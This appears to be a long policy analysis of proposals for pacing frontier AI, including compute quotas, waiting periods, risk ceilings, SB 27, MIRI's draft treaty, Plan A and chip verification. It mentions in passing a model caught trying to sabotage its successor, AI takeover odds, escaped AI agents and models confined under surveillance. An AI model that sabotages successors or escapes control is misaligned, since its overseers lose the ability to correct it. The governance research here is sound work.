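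Internal records would provide better evidence. A company could give evaluators its training schedule in advance, so they could compare it with what happened. They would also need to know how much computing power went to capabilities research before and during the delay. If the chips reserved for pretraining went to experiments instead, the company might recover some of the lost time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a run that started six weeks late would need about 13% less computing power for the same result. A 100-day run could then finish in 87 days, recovering 13 of the 42 days lost.

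The 14-day wait is easier to check, since an evaluator can use computer logs to see which models researchers and their agents used. But Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier", so it could in principle avoid the wait by making many small improvements and counting none of them as an advance. An evaluator would have to examine those decisions as well as the logs.

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and evaluators would need the same kinds of records to confirm that. The public would have to rely on what OpenAI let the evaluators publish. It already has to do this with METR's October assessment of Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted key evidence from it.

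## Proposed speed limits on automated AI research

Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait at any time, so Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer one on every frontier company. In 2026, others proposed different limits, all meant to slow the process by which AI models help build their successors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four designs, ranging from a pause the government could order quickly to a risk ceiling that would take far more preparation. The group wrote it in about a week, shortly after the employees' July statement, and called its ideas tentative.

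A company could break any of these limits by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every limit, including those that don't mention compute, needs an outside auditor who can account for all of a company's chips.

### Reserving compute for customers

A full pause is the simplest design. The government would require frontier companies to use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and to leave any spare chips idle. The companies could keep earning money, but they would have no compute to train new models or run experiments.

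An auditor would have to check that the work recorded as customer use came from customers, and that none of the output ended up in training data. A company could evade the rule by having a friendly firm pose as a customer, use its model to generate training data and sell the data back. It could also save its customers' conversations and train on them. The Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. It worries more that a company could stockpile training data for use after the pause, and that researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. A pause would also stop most safety research that needs a lot of compute.

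Minimum shares would allow some research to continue. In the Project's example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them. The Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they did with the 25%. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of the work and share the benefits with its competitors.

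Researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models if publishing the results would reveal how the models work. The Project suggests starting with a share of about 5%, letting auditors approve some omissions, and raising the share once the system seems to produce more safety research than capabilities research.

Checking how a company divides its compute is mostly an accounting problem. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. The company would then classify the jobs, publish the totals and let an auditor verify them. In their example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers.

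A company could cheat by using computers outside the logging system or by classifying capabilities research as something else. In the full online proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging would not stop a determined company from cheating, but they think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company allowed 5% for capabilities research could be using 11%, more than twice its quota. A looser quota would be easier to enforce because the same error would be a smaller share of it.

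### A waiting period before new models do research

A waiting period limits which models can help with a company's research, but not how much research the company does. The AI Futures Project suggested that AI research use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's version is 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a stricter version might work:

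1. The company takes a snapshot of a model during training and sends an auditor its hash, a short code computed from the model's exact parameters.
2. The waiting period begins. The company may test that snapshot for safety and keep training the model, but may not use the snapshot for any other internal work.
3. After ten days, or perhaps up to 90 under later rules, the company may use it freely. In an emergency, such as an attack by another AI model, the auditor could release one snapshot early.

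The auditor would compare the models running on the company's computers with the hashes on file. Under the Project's narrower rule, which restricts only AI research, the auditor would also have to read logs and decide which work counted as research.

annawang would apply the wait to a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so that a company couldn't avoid the wait through a series of small improvements. A company could also try to avoid it by renting a competitor's newest model, or by letting an outside firm do research with its own new model and then acquiring the results. To prevent this, auditors would need to know where a company's ideas came from as well as what ran on its chips.

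Companies now use their best models internally before the public sees them. If they had to wait nine months to use a model for research but could sell it at once, the public would often get it first, which might be a useful side effect of the wait.

A toy example shows how much research a wait would prevent. Suppose that AI multiplies the speed of research by M, and that M doubles every d months. A company that has to use models L months old gets the multiplier from L months ago:

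M(t − L) = M(t) × 2^(−L/d)

If the research multiplier M doubles every six months, a 14-day wait reduces it by about 5% and a three-month wait by about 29%. A company whose newest model would make its research four times as fast would instead do research 3.8 times as fast with the 14-day wait and 2.8 times as fast with the three-month wait.

| Time for the multiplier to double | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Three-month wait | Nine-month wait |
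|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3% | 11% | 16% | 41% |
| 6 months | 5% | 20% | 29% | 65% |
| 3 months | 10% | 37% | 50% | 88% |

The same wait has a larger effect when progress is faster, because a model of a given age is then further behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research would expect the rule to place little burden on companies, and so could accept it.

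The example assumes a fixed doubling time, but slower research would also delay the next models. That would slow later research, so the losses would accumulate.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Compute and model age are only rough indicators of danger. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious design would limit the danger directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors with the same access as employees. They would estimate the chance that a company's planned work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. If the average of their estimates exceeded a set ceiling, the company would have to change its plans.

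This would reward a company for making its work safer as well as for slowing down. A company could stay under the ceiling by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, or by withdrawing a model caught trying to sabotage its successor. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster.

The Project's example is a ceiling of about 1% a month. It supposes that, at full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and about 40% under the ceiling. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total would be

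1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But companies that had to stay under a ceiling would probably take longer than 18 months. If they took 30, the same 1% would add up to about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling below 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on the total as well. Even 1% is far higher than other industries accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

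A company could evade the ceiling without hiding anything, by persuading the assessors that its models were safe. Nobody can reliably estimate such risks, so it would be hard to tell an assessor who gave in to pressure from one who made an honest mistake. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder if every company had the same compute quota.

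### How much delay the limits would cause

The AI Futures Project estimates delays to two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best people at AI research and can fully automate it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work, so it is close to AGI. Lifland gives median delays for both. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

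| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The 14-day figures assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The delay to TED-AI is roughly twice as long as the wait, because slower research delays each new generation of models. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

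Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In September he had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal would provide about four months.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run would have even less effect. Lifland estimates that postponing the run by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Research on algorithms continues in the meantime, creating a backlog of unused improvements that Lifland calls a "software overhang." He worries that this backlog could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumes, or that a rival could steal the methods.

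The estimates depend on a model of a feedback loop. People and AI agents run experiments that improve algorithms, and better algorithms and more compute produce more capable AI, which then speeds up the research. The model also tracks "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), the model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a slowdown would reduce companies' revenue and chip spending, or that faster progress would attract more investment.

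Small changes to the model shift the forecast more than most of the proposed rules do. In ronbodkin's version, AI is slow to learn whether an improvement on a test reflects anything of real value, and TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If AI learns this as quickly as the Project assumes, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. That 20-month difference is at least four times the delay from a 60- to 90-day wait. Lifland stresses that his numbers are medians of wide distributions. They are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

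A cap on research compute might delay AI for longer. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would postpone the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. A simple formula in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests why:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

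Cutting research compute from 64% of the total to 15% multiplies progress by (15/64)^0.45, or about 0.52, even if the company keeps the same amount of research labor. The actual slowdown would be larger because AI researchers also run on chips. But the cap is a share of a growing total. If total compute grows 2.8-fold a year (a 180% increase), the company's research compute would return to its previous level in about 17 months.

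METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the true share is less than half, because a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more compute for their experiments. If so, limiting compute is more promising than limiting which models can do research. But the argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and its actual compute records would be much better evidence.

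None of these estimates shows whether the extra time would make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to study where the compute for safety research should come from. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that to 51% in Gan's baseline without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

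This is awkward for the Project's plan, which cuts research rather than customers' share. But the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only until a deadline, so the model does not test a slowdown of many years. The result also depends on an assumed link between compute spent on safety research and the danger it removes.

### Quotas or safety tests

Amodei supports a waiting period but would rather block particular models than ration compute. He wants the government to be able to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model if its capabilities have outpaced its safety and security. A company with good safeguards could then continue at full speed, whereas a compute quota would slow every company.

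In August, the AI Futures Project favored a similar idea, a risk ceiling, as the best system in principle. This was partly because most of the delay from a fixed compute quota comes early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. By November, the group wanted to start with quotas or waiting periods. Westover (2026) gives the main reason in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them for approval, and they might end up approving what the companies would have done anyway.

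Westover's other objection is that a company can be dangerous without using a dangerous model, since a rival might steal its algorithms and build one. Restrictions that take effect only when the danger is clear may also come too late. Westover would start with a six-month wait, a cap on research compute, or both, while companies improve their security and researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

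Westover has the better case for the next year or two, since auditors can count chips and check a model's age now but can't yet measure the risk of a takeover. Quotas would become harder to defend if risk assessment improved, because they would keep slowing companies that had shown their models were safe. Companies could also manipulate quotas. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game and would combine them with safety tests and speed limits. He expects politicians to act eventually, and thinks they will do something blunt, such as shutting down a company or two, if nobody has prepared a workable rule.

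*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as equal to or slightly better than deployment lags, but favors using both if politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag matters more once AI does most of the work.

The underlying disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, longer than the United States can wait alone. The Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That is longer than the current gap, which it estimates at four to eight months, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods.

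### Conditional triggers

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is more cautious about slowing AI. In August 2026 it assessed the employees' statement and found reasonable evidence that companies were automating more of their research, but mixed evidence that this had sped up progress. Anthropic's tests showed an acceleration, while Epoch AI's did not. IFP also gave more weight than the AI Futures Project to the possible harms of a slowdown, such as delayed cures for diseases.

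It therefore proposed an "if-then" approach. The government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening defenses against misuse. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do now, but not so fast that nobody could respond.

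IFP did not say where the thresholds should be. For the near term, it recommended 23 preparatory measures that it thought would be worthwhile even if the dangers proved small. These include giving at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the federal body that tests AI models), building a data center to demonstrate that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing, and improving intelligence on foreign AI projects.

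Conditional rules could attract people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects no dramatic acceleration can support a threshold that they think companies will probably never reach. But a threshold is useful only if officials can tell when a company has reached it. Suppose the threshold were a doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR's October estimate for Anthropic ranged from well below that to well above it, so even evaluators with unusual access to the company could not have said whether it had reached the threshold. A trigger that is easier to observe, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs, would be less closely related to the danger.

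Officials would also need a response ready before a company crossed the threshold. IFP's preparatory measures would help, though they don't include a law that would take effect automatically.

### Legal authority

The AI Futures Project wrote that the US government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though it acknowledged that some of its proposals might need approval from Congress. A commenter on its post objected that no existing statute mentions compute quotas, frontier training runs or limits on capability, and that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them.

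A president might try to use either of two laws to impose a speed limit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict certain foreign transactions during an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorize tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct how companies allocate materials and facilities. Congress wrote it to increase the production of goods needed for defense, so using it to restrict what data centers do would be a novel interpretation. Courts have been skeptical of such interpretations under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

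Even an agency with authority normally has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and respond to them, which the reader estimated would take 12 to 24 months. Congress would have to pass any new statute before that process began. The reader estimated that the total would be four to six years and concluded that someone should start drafting a bill at once.

Other readers replied that Congress can act within days in an emergency, and that the executive branch had already pressured OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 without a specific law. The reader's estimate is therefore not a minimum. Export rules such as the one on renting chips can also take effect within days, but they rely on long-standing powers that don't cover what an American company does with its own chips in the United States. Informal pressure is fast, but a company could challenge it in court or stop complying when a new president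 took office.

Auditors also need legal authority. METR has seen Anthropic's internal systems only because the company allowed it to, and another reader pointed out that a company could withdraw that access just when an audit was about to restrict its work. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry that a bank can't revoke.

A state may be able to act sooner than Congress. In early December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which combines a cap on research compute with a waiting period. Both would begin on April 1, 2027, for developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they are frank about its weaknesses in *Analyzing SB 27*.

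The largest weakness is an exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms have probably improved enough that a new model below that limit can outperform larger models from several months earlier. A company could therefore avoid the wait by doing its research with small new models. Independent checks of companies' compute reports would also start late, in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

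Even limits that begin in April 2027 may come too late to affect the first fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved to May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, though his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expected it later that year. Congress could also override the law, as several federal bills proposed in 2026 would have done.

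## Proposed international agreements to slow or halt AGI

Limiting how fast American companies develop AI would leave their Chinese rivals free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if American companies stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project thinks it would take about a year. After that, any further delay would depend on decisions in China.

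A joint halt by the United States and China would last longer than a halt by one country alone, but Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years. People who, like Lifland, think making AI safe will take many years therefore want an agreement that includes China and keeps AI chips away from anyone outside it. Two groups have written detailed plans, one to halt development and the other to slow it.

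### A draft treaty to halt development

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded, published the full text of a proposed treaty that governments could adapt. They acknowledged that the political will for one did not yet exist. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, each with a veto, and other countries could join the treaty under that council.

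The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors would see all the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose parameters are public.

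Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and sell access to existing models, but only from sites open to inspectors. The limit of 16 comes from how long a hidden cluster would need to reach the banned level:

time = training compute / (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

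An H100 chip can do about 10^15 useful operations a second under favorable conditions, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

The treaty would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models.

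A government that suspected cheating could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Penalties would begin with sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centers, including those in countries that had never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

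Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use anyway.

The treaty also focuses on training because the models available in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if governments waited until models could automate AI research, they would also have to control how people used the models. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a model writing ordinary software from one improving a training method, which is much harder than detecting a large training run. Models may be close to automating AI research, given what METR found at Anthropic.

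### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which presents a scenario called Plan A. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development. The project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the main steps. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit. After a pause, companies resume training under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most capable people and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

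| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Paused, then resumed under a rising limit |
| Research on algorithms | Banned if it would bring superintelligence closer | Allowed, but companies must disclose it |
| Duration | Until development is safe, possibly decades | Until about 2040 |
| If a country leaves | It must give up its large chip clusters | Its new data centers are in reach of its rival |

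The AI Futures Project doesn't want a permanent halt because it expects any agreement to collapse eventually. In passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group writes that even a well-run halt would "plausibly collapse within a decade or so". If AI development had stopped in the meantime, the race would resume with the safety problem unsolved, perhaps in worse political conditions. The group accepts that a halt would be better if the agreement were stable and more capable models helped little with safety.

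Scher and colleagues doubt that those models would help enough, because the early ones might be unable to solve the problem and any that could solve it might be too dangerous to use. Plan A would confine the models to heavily guarded data centers, where people and other AI systems would watch everything they do. That might work for human-level models, though the hacks of 2026 are a reason to doubt that companies can do it yet.

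Plan A is also meant to discourage either country from leaving the agreement. China would build its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would build its in Mongolia. If the agreement ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Neither side could then use the new chips to race ahead, but each government would first have to build some of its most valuable infrastructure in a country bordering its rival.

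*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The gap is serious because American and Chinese officials would have to agree each time they raised the limit, and nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is.

### How inspectors would find the chips

Large data centers are easy to find. Each H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

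A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in a little over a day. A site with 1,000 would take 12 days, and one with 100 would take about four months. Satellites could therefore miss a project that could break the treaty's main limit within two weeks.

| Method | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Available now | Many sites with about 1,000 H100s and nearly all smaller ones |
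| Chip registry | Sellers have records, but no international registry exists | Smuggled chips, in clusters of any size |
| On-site inspection | Routine for nuclear sites, but needs adapting for chips | Sites nobody suspects, and some clusters of fewer than 100 H100s |
| Whistleblowers | Needs legal protection and offers of asylum | Any project whose staff stay silent, most likely a small one |
| Checks on how chips are used | Needs one to several years of work | Any project on undeclared chips |
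| Tamper-resistant limits inside chips | Needs about two to five years of work | Projects of any size that use older, unmodified chips |

A registry could reveal much smaller clusters, because few companies make AI chips and most buyers leave a record. Factories would report each new chip, and governments would track it from sale to installation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key companies in the supply chain register their production sites with a central verifier.

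Chips already sold are the main difficulty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought the equivalent of 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Under the same favorable conditions as above, even 100,000 would be enough to train a model of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days, if somebody gathered them all in one place. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the remaining 1.5% of a country's chips could still be enough for a large secret project.

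Inspectors at a declared site would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody moved or altered the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which puts tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. Inspectors would need to know where to go, so most inspections would depend on a tip from another source.

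Some reports of violations would come from employees. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large secret project needs builders, technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and any of them might talk. But talking would be very risky in an authoritarian country, and the Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden for 17 years.

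### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who find a chip still can't tell whether it is being used to serve customers or to train a banned model. Operators could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on trusted computers to check that the results match. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe one such scheme, which would need special hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides trust to run the checks without exposing secrets. They think verification of data centers is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

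Another method is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires much more communication between chips than running one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow models to run. This distinction has become less reliable as companies do more reinforcement learning. Slow cables also would not stop AI agents from doing research, since that only requires running them.

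Chips could eventually enforce the rules themselves, for example by shutting down unless several governments renewed a license. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips able to resist covert tampering by a capable government. They think governments could then modify existing chips within another one or two years if they already knew where the chips were.

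The equipment would be cheap by industry standards. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that research teams are already working on parts of the system. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

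Governments could begin an agreement before the technology to verify what chips are doing is ready by having the chips switched off. An inspector can confirm that a data center has no power without knowing anything about AI. The MIRI draft requires a shutdown wherever inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing. Companies would lose the revenue from those chips, so they would oppose this rule much more strongly than one that only required cameras.

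### How better algorithms help a secret project

Every improvement in algorithms lets a smaller cluster do the same work. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A project that needs N chips today will need

N(t) = N / 3^t

chips after t years. A project that needs 10,000 H100s, which satellites can probably find, would need about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. After about six years it would fit on 16 chips and would not have to register at all. Better chips would shorten that time further.

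The limits on training would also lose their effect. After a little more than four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no permission, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The Council could lower the limits, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

The MIRI draft bans research as well as large training runs because research can reduce the computing power that training requires. If a ban slowed the improvement in efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a 10,000-chip project would take about 16 years instead of six to shrink to 16 chips. Progress doesn't come at a steady rate, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computing power about sevenfold, and a similar discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning.

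Plan A is more exposed to this problem because it requires companies to disclose their algorithms, which a secret project could copy. Even so, Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This seems optimistic given the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, at which a project with 1.5% of a leader's computing power would match the leader's present model in about four years. But both estimates could be right, because matching today's models is easier than setting off an intelligence explosion, and research should slow down when few chips are available for experiments. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges internal disagreement and great uncertainty about secret projects.

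### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Nuclear treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The IAEA monitors more than 700 sites with about 1,400 cameras. In the first years after the 1991 START treaty took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's sites. In START, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limits below their existing arsenals, which required each side to retire more than 4,000 warheads.

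Nuclear material is easier to control than AI chips. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one. Physics sets that amount, so it doesn't fall by two-thirds each year, as the computing needed for a given AI capability does. Inspectors can also measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material, and they can find traces of enrichment in dust years later. The same AI chip can do permitted and forbidden work, and the forbidden work may leave no trace on it.

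An agreement on superintelligence would also have to meet a higher standard than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and then tested a nuclear weapon. Most people would still call the treaty a success, because many more countries could have built bombs. But if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone, an agreement on superintelligence with four such failures would achieve little.

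Negotiators would probably have less time as well. START took nine years of on-and-off talks. Talks of that length beginning in December 2026 would end in late 2035, after the median dates for AGI that both Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in April. But a crisis can speed up negotiations. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They had been arguing about a ban for years, and they succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect. An AI agreement could likewise begin by covering only the largest data centers.

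### The position in Washington and Beijing

Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda when Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said afterward that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue, planned another for November and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. He called for "guardrails and brakes" rather than an arms race, as *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports.

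The channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country may build. Scher and colleagues sketch a step-by-step path in which secure channels like this one come early and negotiations over training limits come later. The Institute for Progress has suggested using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, which would be a more substantial step.

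Less than two weeks before the summit, Beijing had reacted angrily to Amodei's first essay on pacing. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026), and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). The objection was partly fair, because an American company's proposal for both countries to slow down is hard to trust when it comes with a request to hold China back. Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

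Chinese leaders may be open to limits on AI despite the hostile reaction. About two weeks later, Xie called AI a "new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation", according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are weak evidence, though, because China is behind and would benefit from a halt, and its officials can endorse limits without giving anything up. A willingness to admit American inspectors to Chinese data centers would be much better evidence.

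American leaders mostly object that slowing down would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who describe scenarios that will not happen (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

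Johnson's argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against a verified joint halt, which would bind China too. Trump's argument applies to both kinds of pause. In Grace's game, mutual restraint is stable only if both players believe the danger is high enough, and a president who thinks the dangers are imaginary has no reason to give up a lead for parity. The AI Futures Project expects that view to change after more alarming incidents, but it wrote Plan A on the assumption that the United States makes good decisions.

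### The case against an agreement

A country could benefit more from a secret AGI project under an agreement than it would now. While everyone is racing, a secret project with few chips falls behind. If everyone else stops, the same project could eventually take the lead, so a government that expects its rival to try this has a reason to start its own. The United States would also find it harder to hide such a project, because its companies have to answer to reporters, courts and employees who can change jobs.

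Penalties would do little to stop the two most important members, the United States and China, from breaking an agreement. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war. The MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place, so either country could resume training within weeks of withdrawing. Plan A would put data centers in Canada and Mongolia to try to solve this problem, but they would increase the number of chips available for a race if the plan to destroy them failed.

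A long halt could also lead to many deaths if advanced AI would otherwise have cured diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths from the start, which is a generous assumption, a 20-year halt would result in 120 million additional deaths, about 1.5% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk unacceptable, and a halt that removed most of a risk that size would easily be worth it by this measure, but someone who puts the risk at 1% would reject the same halt.

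The MIRI draft would reduce the loss by allowing people to use existing models and build specialized ones, such as medical models. Plan A would give up much less. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy still roughly doubles every year in the scenario, although only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. But those growth figures come from the same group's forecasts of what AI can do, so anyone who doubts the forecasts won't find them reassuring.

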